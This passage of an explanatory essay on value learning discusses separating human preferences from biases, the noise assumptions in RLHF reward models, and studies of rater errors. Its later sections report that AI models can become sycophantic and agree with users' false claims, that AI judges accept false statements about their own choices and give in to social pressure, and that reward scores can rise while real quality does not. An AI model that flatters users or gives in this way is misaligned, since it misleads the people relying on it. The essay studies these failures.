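- She prefers dark, but really does enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet.

Two interpretations of the number and three of the chocolate make six pairs of planner and reward function, all of which produce the same bids. Picking the right pair takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that the bids don't contain.

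Letting the bidder choose the number could test for anchoring, but Armstrong argues that this test depends on further assumptions. If she enjoys matching the number, she should choose 0, so that a low bid gives her pleasure. If she knows that numbers bias her, she should choose her true valuation, which cancels the effect. These predictions assume, for instance, that she wants to keep her money and either can spot the bias or believes the number is irrelevant. Without such assumptions, a learner could explain her choice by adding another pleasure to her reward function.

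### Biases that have little in common

Armstrong contrasts anchoring with other biases, including hindsight bias and racial bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that one saw it coming. It distorts people's memory of their own beliefs, so it does not resemble a taste in chocolate. Armstrong says that such biases seem to have different "type signatures", a programming term for the types of input a function takes and output it returns. A learner that had seen only anchoring labelled as a bias might overlook hindsight bias and wrongly count the liking for nuts as a bias.

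Racial bias is a less convincing contrast. In *What are biases, anyway?* (2021), Armstrong himself gave prejudice the same type signature as a preference. He did the same for anchoring, unless it is a flaw in how people estimate quantities. This helps the pessimistic case by adding a second familiar bias that looks like a preference. The post's other examples are more varied. Availability bias gives some information too much weight. Akrasia, or weakness of will, gives short-term preferences more weight than long-term ones, which may be what happens to the woman when the cake trolley arrives.

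People can learn a category even if its members have little in common. For example, a weed is a plant that the gardener doesn't want. Someone who knew a lot of botany but nothing about gardeners couldn't work out which plants are weeds, while someone who knew what gardeners like could learn it from a few examples. Biases may similarly be united by the fact that people would rather not have them. Armstrong describes prejudices this way, as reactions that people don't consciously endorse. If so, the variety of biases is less of an obstacle than it seems, but the learner needs to know something about what people want before the examples will help.

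### Why a smarter learner might still fail

Armstrong illustrates this circularity with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A learner could take this as direct evidence that people prefer peace to war, and war to civil strife. A sensible reader would first ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how warfare and people's preferences have changed since. To answer these questions, the reader must already understand what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. A learner without that understanding can't get it from the quotation. Psychology papers present the same difficulty because psychologists write them for people and leave out what any human reader would take for granted.

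In the pessimistic scenario, D fails to unlock D′. The learner's starred categories still fit the labelled examples, but preferences\* is a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. When the learner makes a mistake, its programmers can add more labels, which improves the categories a little. But in the next area without labels, it again makes large errors or encounters adversarial examples, where its categories and the human ones give very different answers.

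Such errors matter because an AI acts on its classifications. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. If an assistant classed anchoring under preferences\*, it might arrange for the bidder to hear a number close to her bid before every purchase, so that she could match it. If it classed the shopper's liking for nuts under biases\*, it would buy the plain bar to correct for that liking.

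Armstrong argues that making the learner more intelligent would not solve the problem. He points to AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. Even AIXI would misclassify images if its training labels were wrong, or if they included too few ambiguous cases. Suppose every dog in the training photographs is outdoors and every cat is indoors. Even a perfect learner couldn't tell from those labels whether a photograph of a dog on a sofa belongs with the dogs or with the indoor scenes.

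In practice, a person shown those photographs would guess that the labels were about animals, because people label photographs by animal far more often than by location. Knowledge of the people who wrote the labels can therefore make up for a shortage of labels. In the optimistic scenario, a learner gets this knowledge from D′. Armstrong's circularity argument shows that the learner needs some starting point to do this, but leaves open how much.

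### Copying the human ability to read minds

Armstrong suggests that the problem of learning human preferences may be badly posed, in which case no machine could solve it, however clever. This is hard to believe, because people read one another's preferences easily, if imperfectly. Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find effortless, could explain why machines fail where people succeed. Armstrong doesn't think this goes far enough, since it would only mean that the machine has to be cleverer.

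To explain this, Armstrong imagines that the brain contains a "Human Agency Interpreter", a part that takes in other people's behaviour and works out what they want, believe and get wrong. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and he thinks much of it comes from the empathy machinery. If a learner could isolate and copy the interpreter, it could apply the copy to anyone and get roughly the answer a human observer would give.

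The same two scenarios apply to isolating the interpreter. In the optimistic scenario, the learner could reconstruct it from a few examples and a pointer to the Wikipedia page on theory of mind. In the pessimistic scenario, the interpreter is as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are, and only a learner that already has a human theory of mind could pick it out.

However, a learner may not need to find the interpreter in the brain, because people constantly report its conclusions. They say that a friend gave in to temptation, or that a colleague never really wanted the job. A learner can practise predicting what people would say about new cases and check its answers. If it also assumes that these judgements are mostly right, which is a normative assumption, it can use the predictions as labels for preferences and errors. The learner would then adopt people's shared errors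 about one another, and its predictions would be of little use where people have no settled judgement. For everyday cases, though, this approach seems more promising than Armstrong's picture of a tangled module suggests, and language models provide a way to try it.

### Two scenarios or a scale?

Armstrong describes the pessimistic scenario in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one, the three categories are intertwined in a complicated way, and a few examples can't separate them. In the other, they are "not well-defined nor well-separated". A complicated boundary can be learned more accurately with more labels, and a smarter learner may need fewer of them. But where there is no boundary, labels only record what the labellers decided, and even a smarter learner can't discover the right answer. Armstrong's claim that intelligence wouldn't help is convincing only in this second case.

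Some boundaries do seem to be missing. Armstrong asks in a footnote whether someone who eats when hungry has a preference for eating that depends on hunger, or a fixed preference for eating-when-hungry, and says there is no clear distinction. *The Pointers Problem*, a separate essay on value learning, also argues against drawing a sharp line between values and beliefs. These examples don't show that every boundary is missing. A learner could also classify the hunger case either way and still offer food at the right time.

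The two scenarios therefore look more like the ends of a scale, based on how many labels a learner needs and how far it can generalize beyond them. Sammy Martin, a commenter on the post, suggested that comparing what people do with what they approve of could reduce the number of labels needed, even in the pessimistic scenario.

The position on this scale probably varies between domains, and even within a single purchase. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three reasons why someone might pay less for chocolates: they have just heard a low number, the seller is rude, or the chocolates taste disgusting. He expects almost everyone to call the number's influence a bias and the taste's influence a preference. He expects people to disagree about the rude seller, because manners don't change the chocolate but may reasonably affect the choice of seller. In the keyboard experiment, the amounts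 that students offered depended heavily on an irrelevant number, but more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. A learner could have been fairly confident about that ranking while knowing almost nothing about how much they valued either item.

Armstrong's later work also allows for differences between cases. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2022), he said that when an AI extends a concept to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog, there is sometimes one natural extension and sometimes several. He applies this to values in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026). He argues that people know what "human suffering" means in typical situations, but no one can define it for every possible future, which might include uploaded minds and hive minds. This is close to the pessimistic view of how well defined people's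 values are. But he also thinks an AI that could generalise as well as people do could start from a short list of principles, which is close to the optimistic view of how much people would have to tell it.

An experiment could measure how close a domain is to the optimistic or pessimistic scenario. Researchers would label examples of some kinds of bias, leave out other kinds, and test whether the learner recognised them. In a domain near the optimistic scenario, the learner's errors would fall after a few labels and stay low on the kinds it had never seen, whereas near the pessimistic one they would rise sharply with each new kind. Comparing a learner given both D and D′ with one given only D would show whether the labels had helped. The new cases would have to be ones that nobody had written about, because a learner that has read about anchoring can name it without understanding what makes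 it a bias.

The researchers would also need cases on which people agree, such as the number and taste of the chocolates, so that they could mark a learner's answers right or wrong. There is no agreed answer about the rude seller, but they could train several learners on the same labels and compare their answers. If all the learners fitted the labels equally well but still disagreed about the seller, the labels would not be enough to settle the question.

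## What extra information could separate preferences from mistakes?

Besides labelling examples, people could let the learner examine the internal process that produces the behaviour. The impossibility result applies to a learner that knows only the policy π. Two minds with the same policy can work differently inside, so a brain scan or a program's source code might reveal information that observing behaviour can't.

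### Looking inside

In a follow-up to his post on the two scenarios, Armstrong distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs, which amounts to knowing π. White-box knowledge adds its internal parts and the connections between them. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels for those parts, so the learner knows which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

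In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes explained the levels in terms of a robot's software. With black-box access, you can run the program but not read it. With white-box access, you can read the source code, but someone has replaced every name with a random string. With structured white-box access, you can read the code and its names are well chosen.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how much we can learn from the names, using Alice, the poker player whose call could mean that she wants Bob's money or that she wants Bob himself. They write two short programs for her that both estimate her chance of winning. The first uses the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, while the second uses Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call on this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see that the first Alice wants the money and the second is trying to lose.

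This conclusion depends on the variable names. Suppose the number labelled "chance of winning" in the Bob-watching program is really her chance of losing. Then she calls when she is unlikely to lose, so she wants the money, even though the program's instructions are the same. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that inspecting a program this way works only if the names mean what they seem to mean, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

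Armstrong has suggested that a learner could test what an internal variable means by checking how well it predicts something outside the head. If a variable in Alice's brain is high before the hands she wins and low before the hands she loses, "chance of winning" is a reasonable label for it. This works well for beliefs, which are usually about some fact, but less well for preferences, because people can want things that never happen.

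### Why simplicity finds the mechanism but not the labels

Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, adding a part that does nothing leaves the behaviour unchanged. Engineers who infer a mechanism from its inputs and outputs usually choose whichever model works for their purpose. Preferring short descriptions also helps because it removes the idle parts, and Armstrong considers this very effective for getting from a black box to a white box.

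Neither the structure of a diagram of the mind nor the length of its description shows which part is "beliefs" and which is "preferences", because both stay the same if a learner swaps the labels. The learner can also move the boundaries between parts. Armstrong draws a diagram in which beliefs and preferences only carry information to an "action selector", which contains the rest of the mind. This diagram is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where each module ends. It is almost the same as the indifferent reading of the woman's snacks.

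Another commenter objected that dividing things into modules usually makes a description shorter. A program built from reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code, and marking the boundaries adds little length. The commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch sides for the second period. The switch is easy to describe if the description separates each team's aim from its way of playing. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a description shortest probably isn't the one that isolates preferences, and that people find preferences easy to isolate because they have a theory of mind. He added that isolating them might be simple for other observers too, and that this was worth testing.

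The hockey example is persuasive because the teams' aims change while their skills stay the same, which makes it useful for a learner to store the two separately. Separate storage is similarly useful for predicting many people with different aims. But finding the boundary between aims and skills doesn't show whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, because a reading with the preferences negated can have the same boundary. If modularity did reveal the boundary, a few labels could resolve that ambiguity, which would strongly support the optimistic scenario.

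Byrnes doubted that there was any such part to find. The mechanism might contain quantities a, b, c and d, with preferences given by some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers compute. Statisticians similarly compute an inflation rate from shop prices, using weights they have chosen. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot or another person, but thought they might still be a "natural" abstraction once people had worked out what they meant by "preferences". If Byrnes is right, a perfect scan of the woman at the cake trolley would give the learner a, b, c and d, but the learner would have to learn f from the people who judge her.

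### Assumptions about how a mind is built

Armstrong proposes adding structural assumptions, which describe how the parts of a mind behave and fit together. They include normative assumptions but can also concern beliefs and other internal features. Some are almost trivial, such as requiring that observations update beliefs and preferences, which in turn update the action selector. This requirement excludes diagrams with the wrong connections, but a learner could still swap the "beliefs" and "preferences" labels or reduce both modules to ones that merely pass information along.

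A stronger assumption is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. A learner could measure how much each observation alters each module, and reject the label "preferences" for any module that changes whenever the person looks around the room. This rules out both the swapped labels and the greedy reading, in which the preferences module contains nearly everything in the mind, including perception.

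Assuming that preferences change slowly doesn't rule out the indifferent or negated readings, because the woman's reward is always zero on the first and −R on the second, which changes as slowly as R. To exclude the indifferent reading, the learner could also require that altering the preferences module would alter what she does. To choose between R and −R, it could use an assumption suggested in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, that the feeling of regret is bad. Her looking miserable after eating the cake would then count against the reading on which she wanted it.

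These assumptions have exceptions. For example, appetite can change within an hour, and a belief about where Paris is can last a lifetime. Some assumptions, such as the one about the shopper's list in *Anchoring vs taste*, also apply only to certain kinds of mind. Armstrong would therefore add many more, such as that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises and that red faces and shouting indicate anger. He hopes that the concept of a preference will become so detailed that only real preferences fit it.

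### Preferences inside mental models

In an earlier research agenda, Armstrong proposed looking for preferences in the mental models that people use to imagine alternatives. He defines a partial preference as a comparison between two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Two people with the same policy could make different mental comparisons, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, a choice that nothing about the brain forces people to make.

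The learner would elicit partial preferences with short hypothetical questions, because longer questioning can create new preferences. It would give each partial preference a weight, extend it to new situations, and combine them into a single utility function. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

This method could separate some wants from false beliefs. Armstrong imagines someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. The AI would record the wishes to be happy and respected, and if dating that person wouldn't do this, the AI would steer them away. The cake trolley is a harder case, because the woman might imagine both that cake would taste better than fruit and that she would rather be someone who eats fruit. Both are partial preferences, so the conclusion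 depends on their weights. Someone still has to decide how much a passing desire counts against a considered one, which is close to deciding whether temptation is a bias.

Charlie Steiner, who was sympathetic to the project, compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before much larger models with far fewer hand-designed features did better. He also suspected that eliciting partial preferences hid much of the difficulty. An AI may already need a general ability to interpret people as having beliefs and desires before it can recognise a partial preference and the mental model behind it. The steps that use people's views about how to reason also seemed risky to him, because people often say things about reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

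Steiner's concern about hidden difficulty seems right, since an AI that could interpret people that well would have solved much of the original problem. The comparison with image recognition is less damaging, because the larger models still learned from photographs that people had labelled, even though they did without most of the hand-designed features.

### What people do and what they approve of

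People often disapprove of their own actions, and Sammy Martin suggested learning from the difference between what they do and what they approve of. This doesn't require access to the brain. The proposal assumes that the same beliefs and preferences produce both a person's actions and their approval, but that different biases affect each. For example, people give less weight to the future in what they do than in what they say they want. Any difference between action and approval would then be due to bias. Martin accepted that the learner would still need some labels.

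A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let u be how much more the woman values cake than fruit, b₁ the bias in her actions and b₂ the bias in what she approves of. The learner observes

action = u + b₁

approval = u + b₂

and subtracting gives

action − approval = b₁ − b₂

The preference u has cancelled out. Suppose that when the trolley arrives, she acts as if cake were better by 1, but afterwards judges that fruit would have been better by 1. The learner observes +1 and −1, and all of these explanations fit:

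| Explanation | u | b₁ (action) | b₂ (approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is tempted when she acts and honest when she judges | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| She acts on her real taste and says what sounds healthy | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| She has no preference, and both are biased | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| She strongly prefers fruit, and both are biased towards cake | −3 | +4 | +2 |

Adding any number to u and subtracting it from both biases doesn't change what the learner observes, so to find u, the learner must assume that one source is unbiased or know the size of its bias. A third source, such as her friends' opinion of what she wants, adds another equation but also another unknown bias. If the learner assumed that most of its sources were unbiased, it could take the answer most of them agreed on, but this is also a normative assumption.

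If u is the same in both cases, a gap of 2 between the sources means that at least one is wrong by 1 or more. The learner can then ask for labels where the sources disagree, which could save people a lot of work. But comparing the sources can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. For example, a number on a wheel might lower what the shopper pays for chocolate and what she says it is worth by the same amount, so no gap would appear.

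Martin's account also assumes that people want the same thing when they act as when they judge. If the woman really wants cake at four o'clock and fruit at six, the gap between what she does and what she later approves of comes from a change in preference, and the learner would wrongly call it a bias.

### Combining the two in practice

When *Future directions for ambitious value learning* appeared in 2018, its author knew of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between what people say and what they do. Researchers have since tried it for films. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe how one of them ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. They model each film as having two qualities, enrichment (u), which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation (v), which is its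 immediate appeal. Choices and ratings mix these in different proportions:

choice = λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

rating = λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

Here λ_C and λ_F, which are between 0 and 1, are the weights on enrichment. Unlike in Martin's version, the same temptation affects both sources, so a learner that knows the weights can solve for u and v. Suppose a film scores 7 when someone chooses it and 5 when they rate it. If the weight on enrichment is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, the film's enrichment is 4 and its temptation is 8. If the weights are reversed, its enrichment is 8 and its temptation is 4. The scores are consistent with both cases. Anwar and colleagues rule out the reversed case by assuming that enrichment always has more weight in ratings than in choices, because people usually reflect more when they rate something.

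The researchers assumed more when they applied the model to MovieLens, a website where people rate films. They set λ_F to 1, so a film's rating measures its enrichment exactly. In simulations based on these ratings, their recommender gave users more enrichment than recommenders that relied on ratings or choices alone. MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people chose, so the researchers reconstructed choices from the times of the ratings. They then treated the fitted model as true when comparing the recommenders. The simulations support the method if ratings are free of temptation, but they don't test that assumption.

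Ratings have biases too. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites research by Adomavicius and colleagues in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own rating towards it. The paper's main finding is that people predict their own ratings of films they haven't seen better than recommender systems do, so asking for their predictions provides information that their past ratings don't. But someone who overrates serious films could make the same mistake in both the prediction and the rating, which would make their predictions look very accurate.

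Economists call the gap between what people say they would do and what they do "hypothetical bias", and usually attribute it to errors in the statements rather than the choices. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions earlier researchers used to connect statements with choices. Some limited how far the preferences behind them could differ, and others attributed every discrepancy to biased information. Méango and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that the same hidden traits influence both a person's answers and their decisions. For example, a job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting a job at any wage differs from one who reports 90% only when the wage is high, even if both exaggerate.

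They applied this to retirement. An American survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or poor, and later recorded what happened. According to their answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect on their actual decisions was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller figure. This helps predict what people will do, but it doesn't show whether those who kept working despite poor health were making a mistake. In the example of the woman's snacks, a method that aims to predict decisions would treat her choice of cake as the fact to explain, while Anwar and colleagues would give more weight to her later judgement.

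A learner given more kinds of feedback still has to decide which kind to trust. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, across ten simulated tasks. Some kinds produced agents as good as the expert in three of the tasks, but results were much worse in others. Software generated all the feedback from the same true reward, sometimes with random noise added, so the experiment couldn't show what a learner should do when people's ratings have one systematic bias and their demonstrations another.

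### Fewer assumptions or the same ones elsewhere

Extra information reduces the number of normative assumptions if people can state a general rule once and the learner can apply it to cases nobody has judged. One such rule is that preferences change slowly, though it has exceptions. Another is that people are less biased when they reflect than when they act, at least where that is true. Under this second rule, Martin's comparison could replace many individual labels.

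A brain scan without labels leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide which parts count as preferences. Checking beliefs against the world would save some of that work. With partial preferences, a single assumption settles where to look for preferences, but whether giving in to temptation counts as a mistake still depends largely on the choice of weights. More kinds of feedback can average out random mistakes, but someone still has to decide which source to believe when their biases differ.

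## What goes wrong when mistakes are treated as random noise?

The usual scoring rule in RLHF, which treats raters' mistakes as random, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B measure how good the answers are by the rater's own preferences, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and a rater with infinite β never makes one. A rater with negative β tends to pick the worse answer. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two options, and statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model.

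Choices reveal only the product β(r_A − r_B). A careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can produce the same record, so developers usually set β to 1, and any difference in carefulness then changes the size of the reward scores. Reversing the signs of β and of all the rewards also leaves every probability unchanged. The same choices therefore also fit a rater who tends to pick the option they like less, as in the negated reading of the woman's snacks. Developers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is positive.

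Milli (2022) justifies this formula in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. Suppose an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this fact, the Boltzmann one has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. This is a good argument if the observer knows nothing else. An observer who also knew that raters favour long answers could apply the same principle and get a formula with an extra term for length.

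### Where language models depend on the formula

Most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley-Terry reward models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the scores given to responses to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the model's usefulness to its simple training objective and says it doesn't capture every source of variation in preferences.

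Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. These methods make the same assumptions about how people choose (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*).

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Mathematics and coding came early because a program can check the results. RLHF, which shaped open-ended qualities that no program can verify, came last because the team thought the model was most likely to exploit flaws in the reward at that stage. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. The assumption about raters' mistakes therefore matters most where developers have no other way to check the answers.

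### Noise shrinks a preference, but bias can reverse it

Suppose answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but confident. By the raters' own preferences, A is better by 1. With β = 1, the formula predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. A learner can run the calculation backwards. If A wins a share w of the comparisons, the estimated gap is

r_A − r_B = ln(w / (1 − w))

and a share of 73% gives the true gap of 1.

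Now suppose a software fault flips 20% of the labels at random. A then wins about 64% of the time (0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%), and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.57. The learner underestimates how much better A is but still ranks it first, as it would at any rate of random flipping below half.

The result changes if the raters share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If B's confidence always adds 2 to its apparent quality, the raters choose as though A were worse by 1. A then wins only 27% of comparisons, so the learner ranks B first.

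| Errors in the labels | Share of comparisons A wins | Estimated gap (true gap is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random slips in the formula | 73% | 1.00 |
| A further 20% of labels flipped at random | 64% | 0.57 |
| A constant bias of 2 towards B | 27% | −1.00 |

More data doesn't correct the bias. The learner's estimate of −1 has a margin of error of about ±0.44 after 100 comparisons and about ±0.04 after 10,000, so the estimate becomes ten times more precise but is still wrong. Lowering β for comparisons that seem biased would make the learner rely on them less, but someone would first have to recognise the bias.

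Random errors can be fairly harmless even when they are common. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, yet learning followed the same trend as with perfect labels. The fit was slightly less tight, possibly because it takes more samples to average out the noise. However, the researchers generated these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the errors exactly matched the learner's assumptions.

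Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that averaging works only when errors are independent and centred on a stable preference. They suggest that stressful working conditions could violate these requirements, for example if annotators under strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't yet measured any such effect. If many annotators did share such a shift, checking whether they agreed with one another wouldn't reveal it.

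The formula can also treat differences in taste as noise, because it allows only one reward per answer. If half the raters prefer A and half prefer B by the same amount, each answer wins 50% of the time, and the learner gives the two answers equal rewards. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons alone can't identify such groups, and a learner would need rankings of at least three answers. People's preferences also sometimes run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

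Temptation also causes errors in a consistent direction. Milli analysed a person who first chooses a menu and then picks from it under temptation. A learner that treats the person as rational and looks only at the final picks can't recover what the person wanted beforehand. Choices between menus are more informative. Someone who prefers a trolley with only fruit to one with fruit and cake probably expects the cake to tempt them. Milli proved that a learner can efficiently recover the earlier preferences from such choices if the person correctly foresees the temptation.

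### Choices that people don't notice have changed

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some evidence on whether raters would notice a wrong label if they saw it again. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For some pairs, they also explained their choice on a page that was meant to show only the answer they had chosen. For four pairs per person, the page secretly showed the other answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

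The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped-in answer, while 34.5% matched the answer the person had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Some participants may have remembered their reasons and barely read the page.

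The experiment shows that a rater's later explanation, or failure to object, is weak evidence that a label is right. It doesn't show that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong, because the swap changed only what the participants saw after choosing. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the label records what the rater picked. Ordinary raters also don't usually have to write explanations, and writing them might make people more or less likely to notice a swap.

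Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The low agreement could reflect carelessness, different tastes or a lack of settled preferences.

Replacing the raters with AI judges brings another problem, which is that some models accept false statements about what they chose. Wu tested fifteen language models released in 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other. Nine models accepted this false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their reasons to reject the false statement. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1,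 which went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A judge that gives in this often would reproduce the errors of whoever was questioning it.

### Corrupting the labels themselves

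In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The signal halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. These figures are close to the formula's prediction that a true gap of 1 halves when about 23.5% of labels are flipped at random.

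Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the human choice the higher score, hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. This also fits the worked example, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and random flips shrink the gaps between scores but usually don't reverse the order. However, with 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Some of these changes made it agree with people and others made it disagree, so their effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out.

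Wu then used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones when scored by the model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of options grew. Picking the highest score from a larger set is bound to have this effect, but a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

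The same error rate did far more harm when Wu swapped the labels on the closest comparisons. Swapping the closest 30% nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the most clear-cut 30% left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close comparisons. The AI judges were also more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their preference was weak, so real mistakes may be concentrated in the comparisons where they do the most damage. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than the two Wu trained and may tolerate more errors.

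### Raters who misjudge what the AI can do

A rater can also give a misleading label because of a false belief about the AI. Dandekar and colleagues describe someone comparing two routes for a self-driving car. One is direct but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from it. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road because it is faster. A car trained on that preference may take the cliff road and, if it drives less than perfectly, go over the edge.

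A second rater with the same preference for a quick and safe arrival would choose the longer route if they expected the car to make mistakes. The standard formula attributes the difference between these raters to chance or to how much they value speed. If most raters overestimate the car's ability, their errors are biased rather than random.

To test whether beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of driving videos, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and evened out the groups. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small,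 and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence.

The researchers used a simulation to measure how a rater's false beliefs about how often an agent moves at random affect the agent's average return. The agent moved around a grid with a reward of 200 at the goal, a penalty of 200 at the cliff and a small penalty for each step. When the agent made no random moves, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, while labels from a rater who expected 30% of moves to be random led to 1.71. But accurate beliefs didn't always help. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, labels from a rater who wrongly expected none led to a higher average return (3.11) than labels from a rater who expected 10% (1.47).

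Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour while they work.

### How a small bias becomes flattery

The worst effects of a bias can appear after the reward model has learned it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how this happens with sycophancy, language models' tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them even when the users are wrong. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". The correct answer is no, so the model can either agree with the user or correct the mistake.

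Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard mathematical description, reinforcement learning then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here k is how strongly training pursues the reward. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another,

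new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(k × gap)

With a gap of 0.41, each unit increase in k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10. Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees.

Real scores vary within each group of answers. For small k, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the probability of agreeing is approximately

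k × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the probability before training. If the model is already almost certain to correct the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the bias has little effect.

Even if raters prefer agreement most of the time, training may not favour it. A few agreeing answers that lose very badly can bring the average reward for agreement below that for correction. Strong optimisation can also reverse which of the two is favoured, because the result depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring answers.

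The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using a large set of questions in which the user expressed a doubtful or mistaken view. They generated 128 answers to each question with a language model, instructing it to agree with the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. On these questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and the increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. On the rest, it reduced sycophancy.

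These results support the proposed mechanism, though the reward models favoured correction on most questions. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the two instructions may have produced different writing styles. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging tone.

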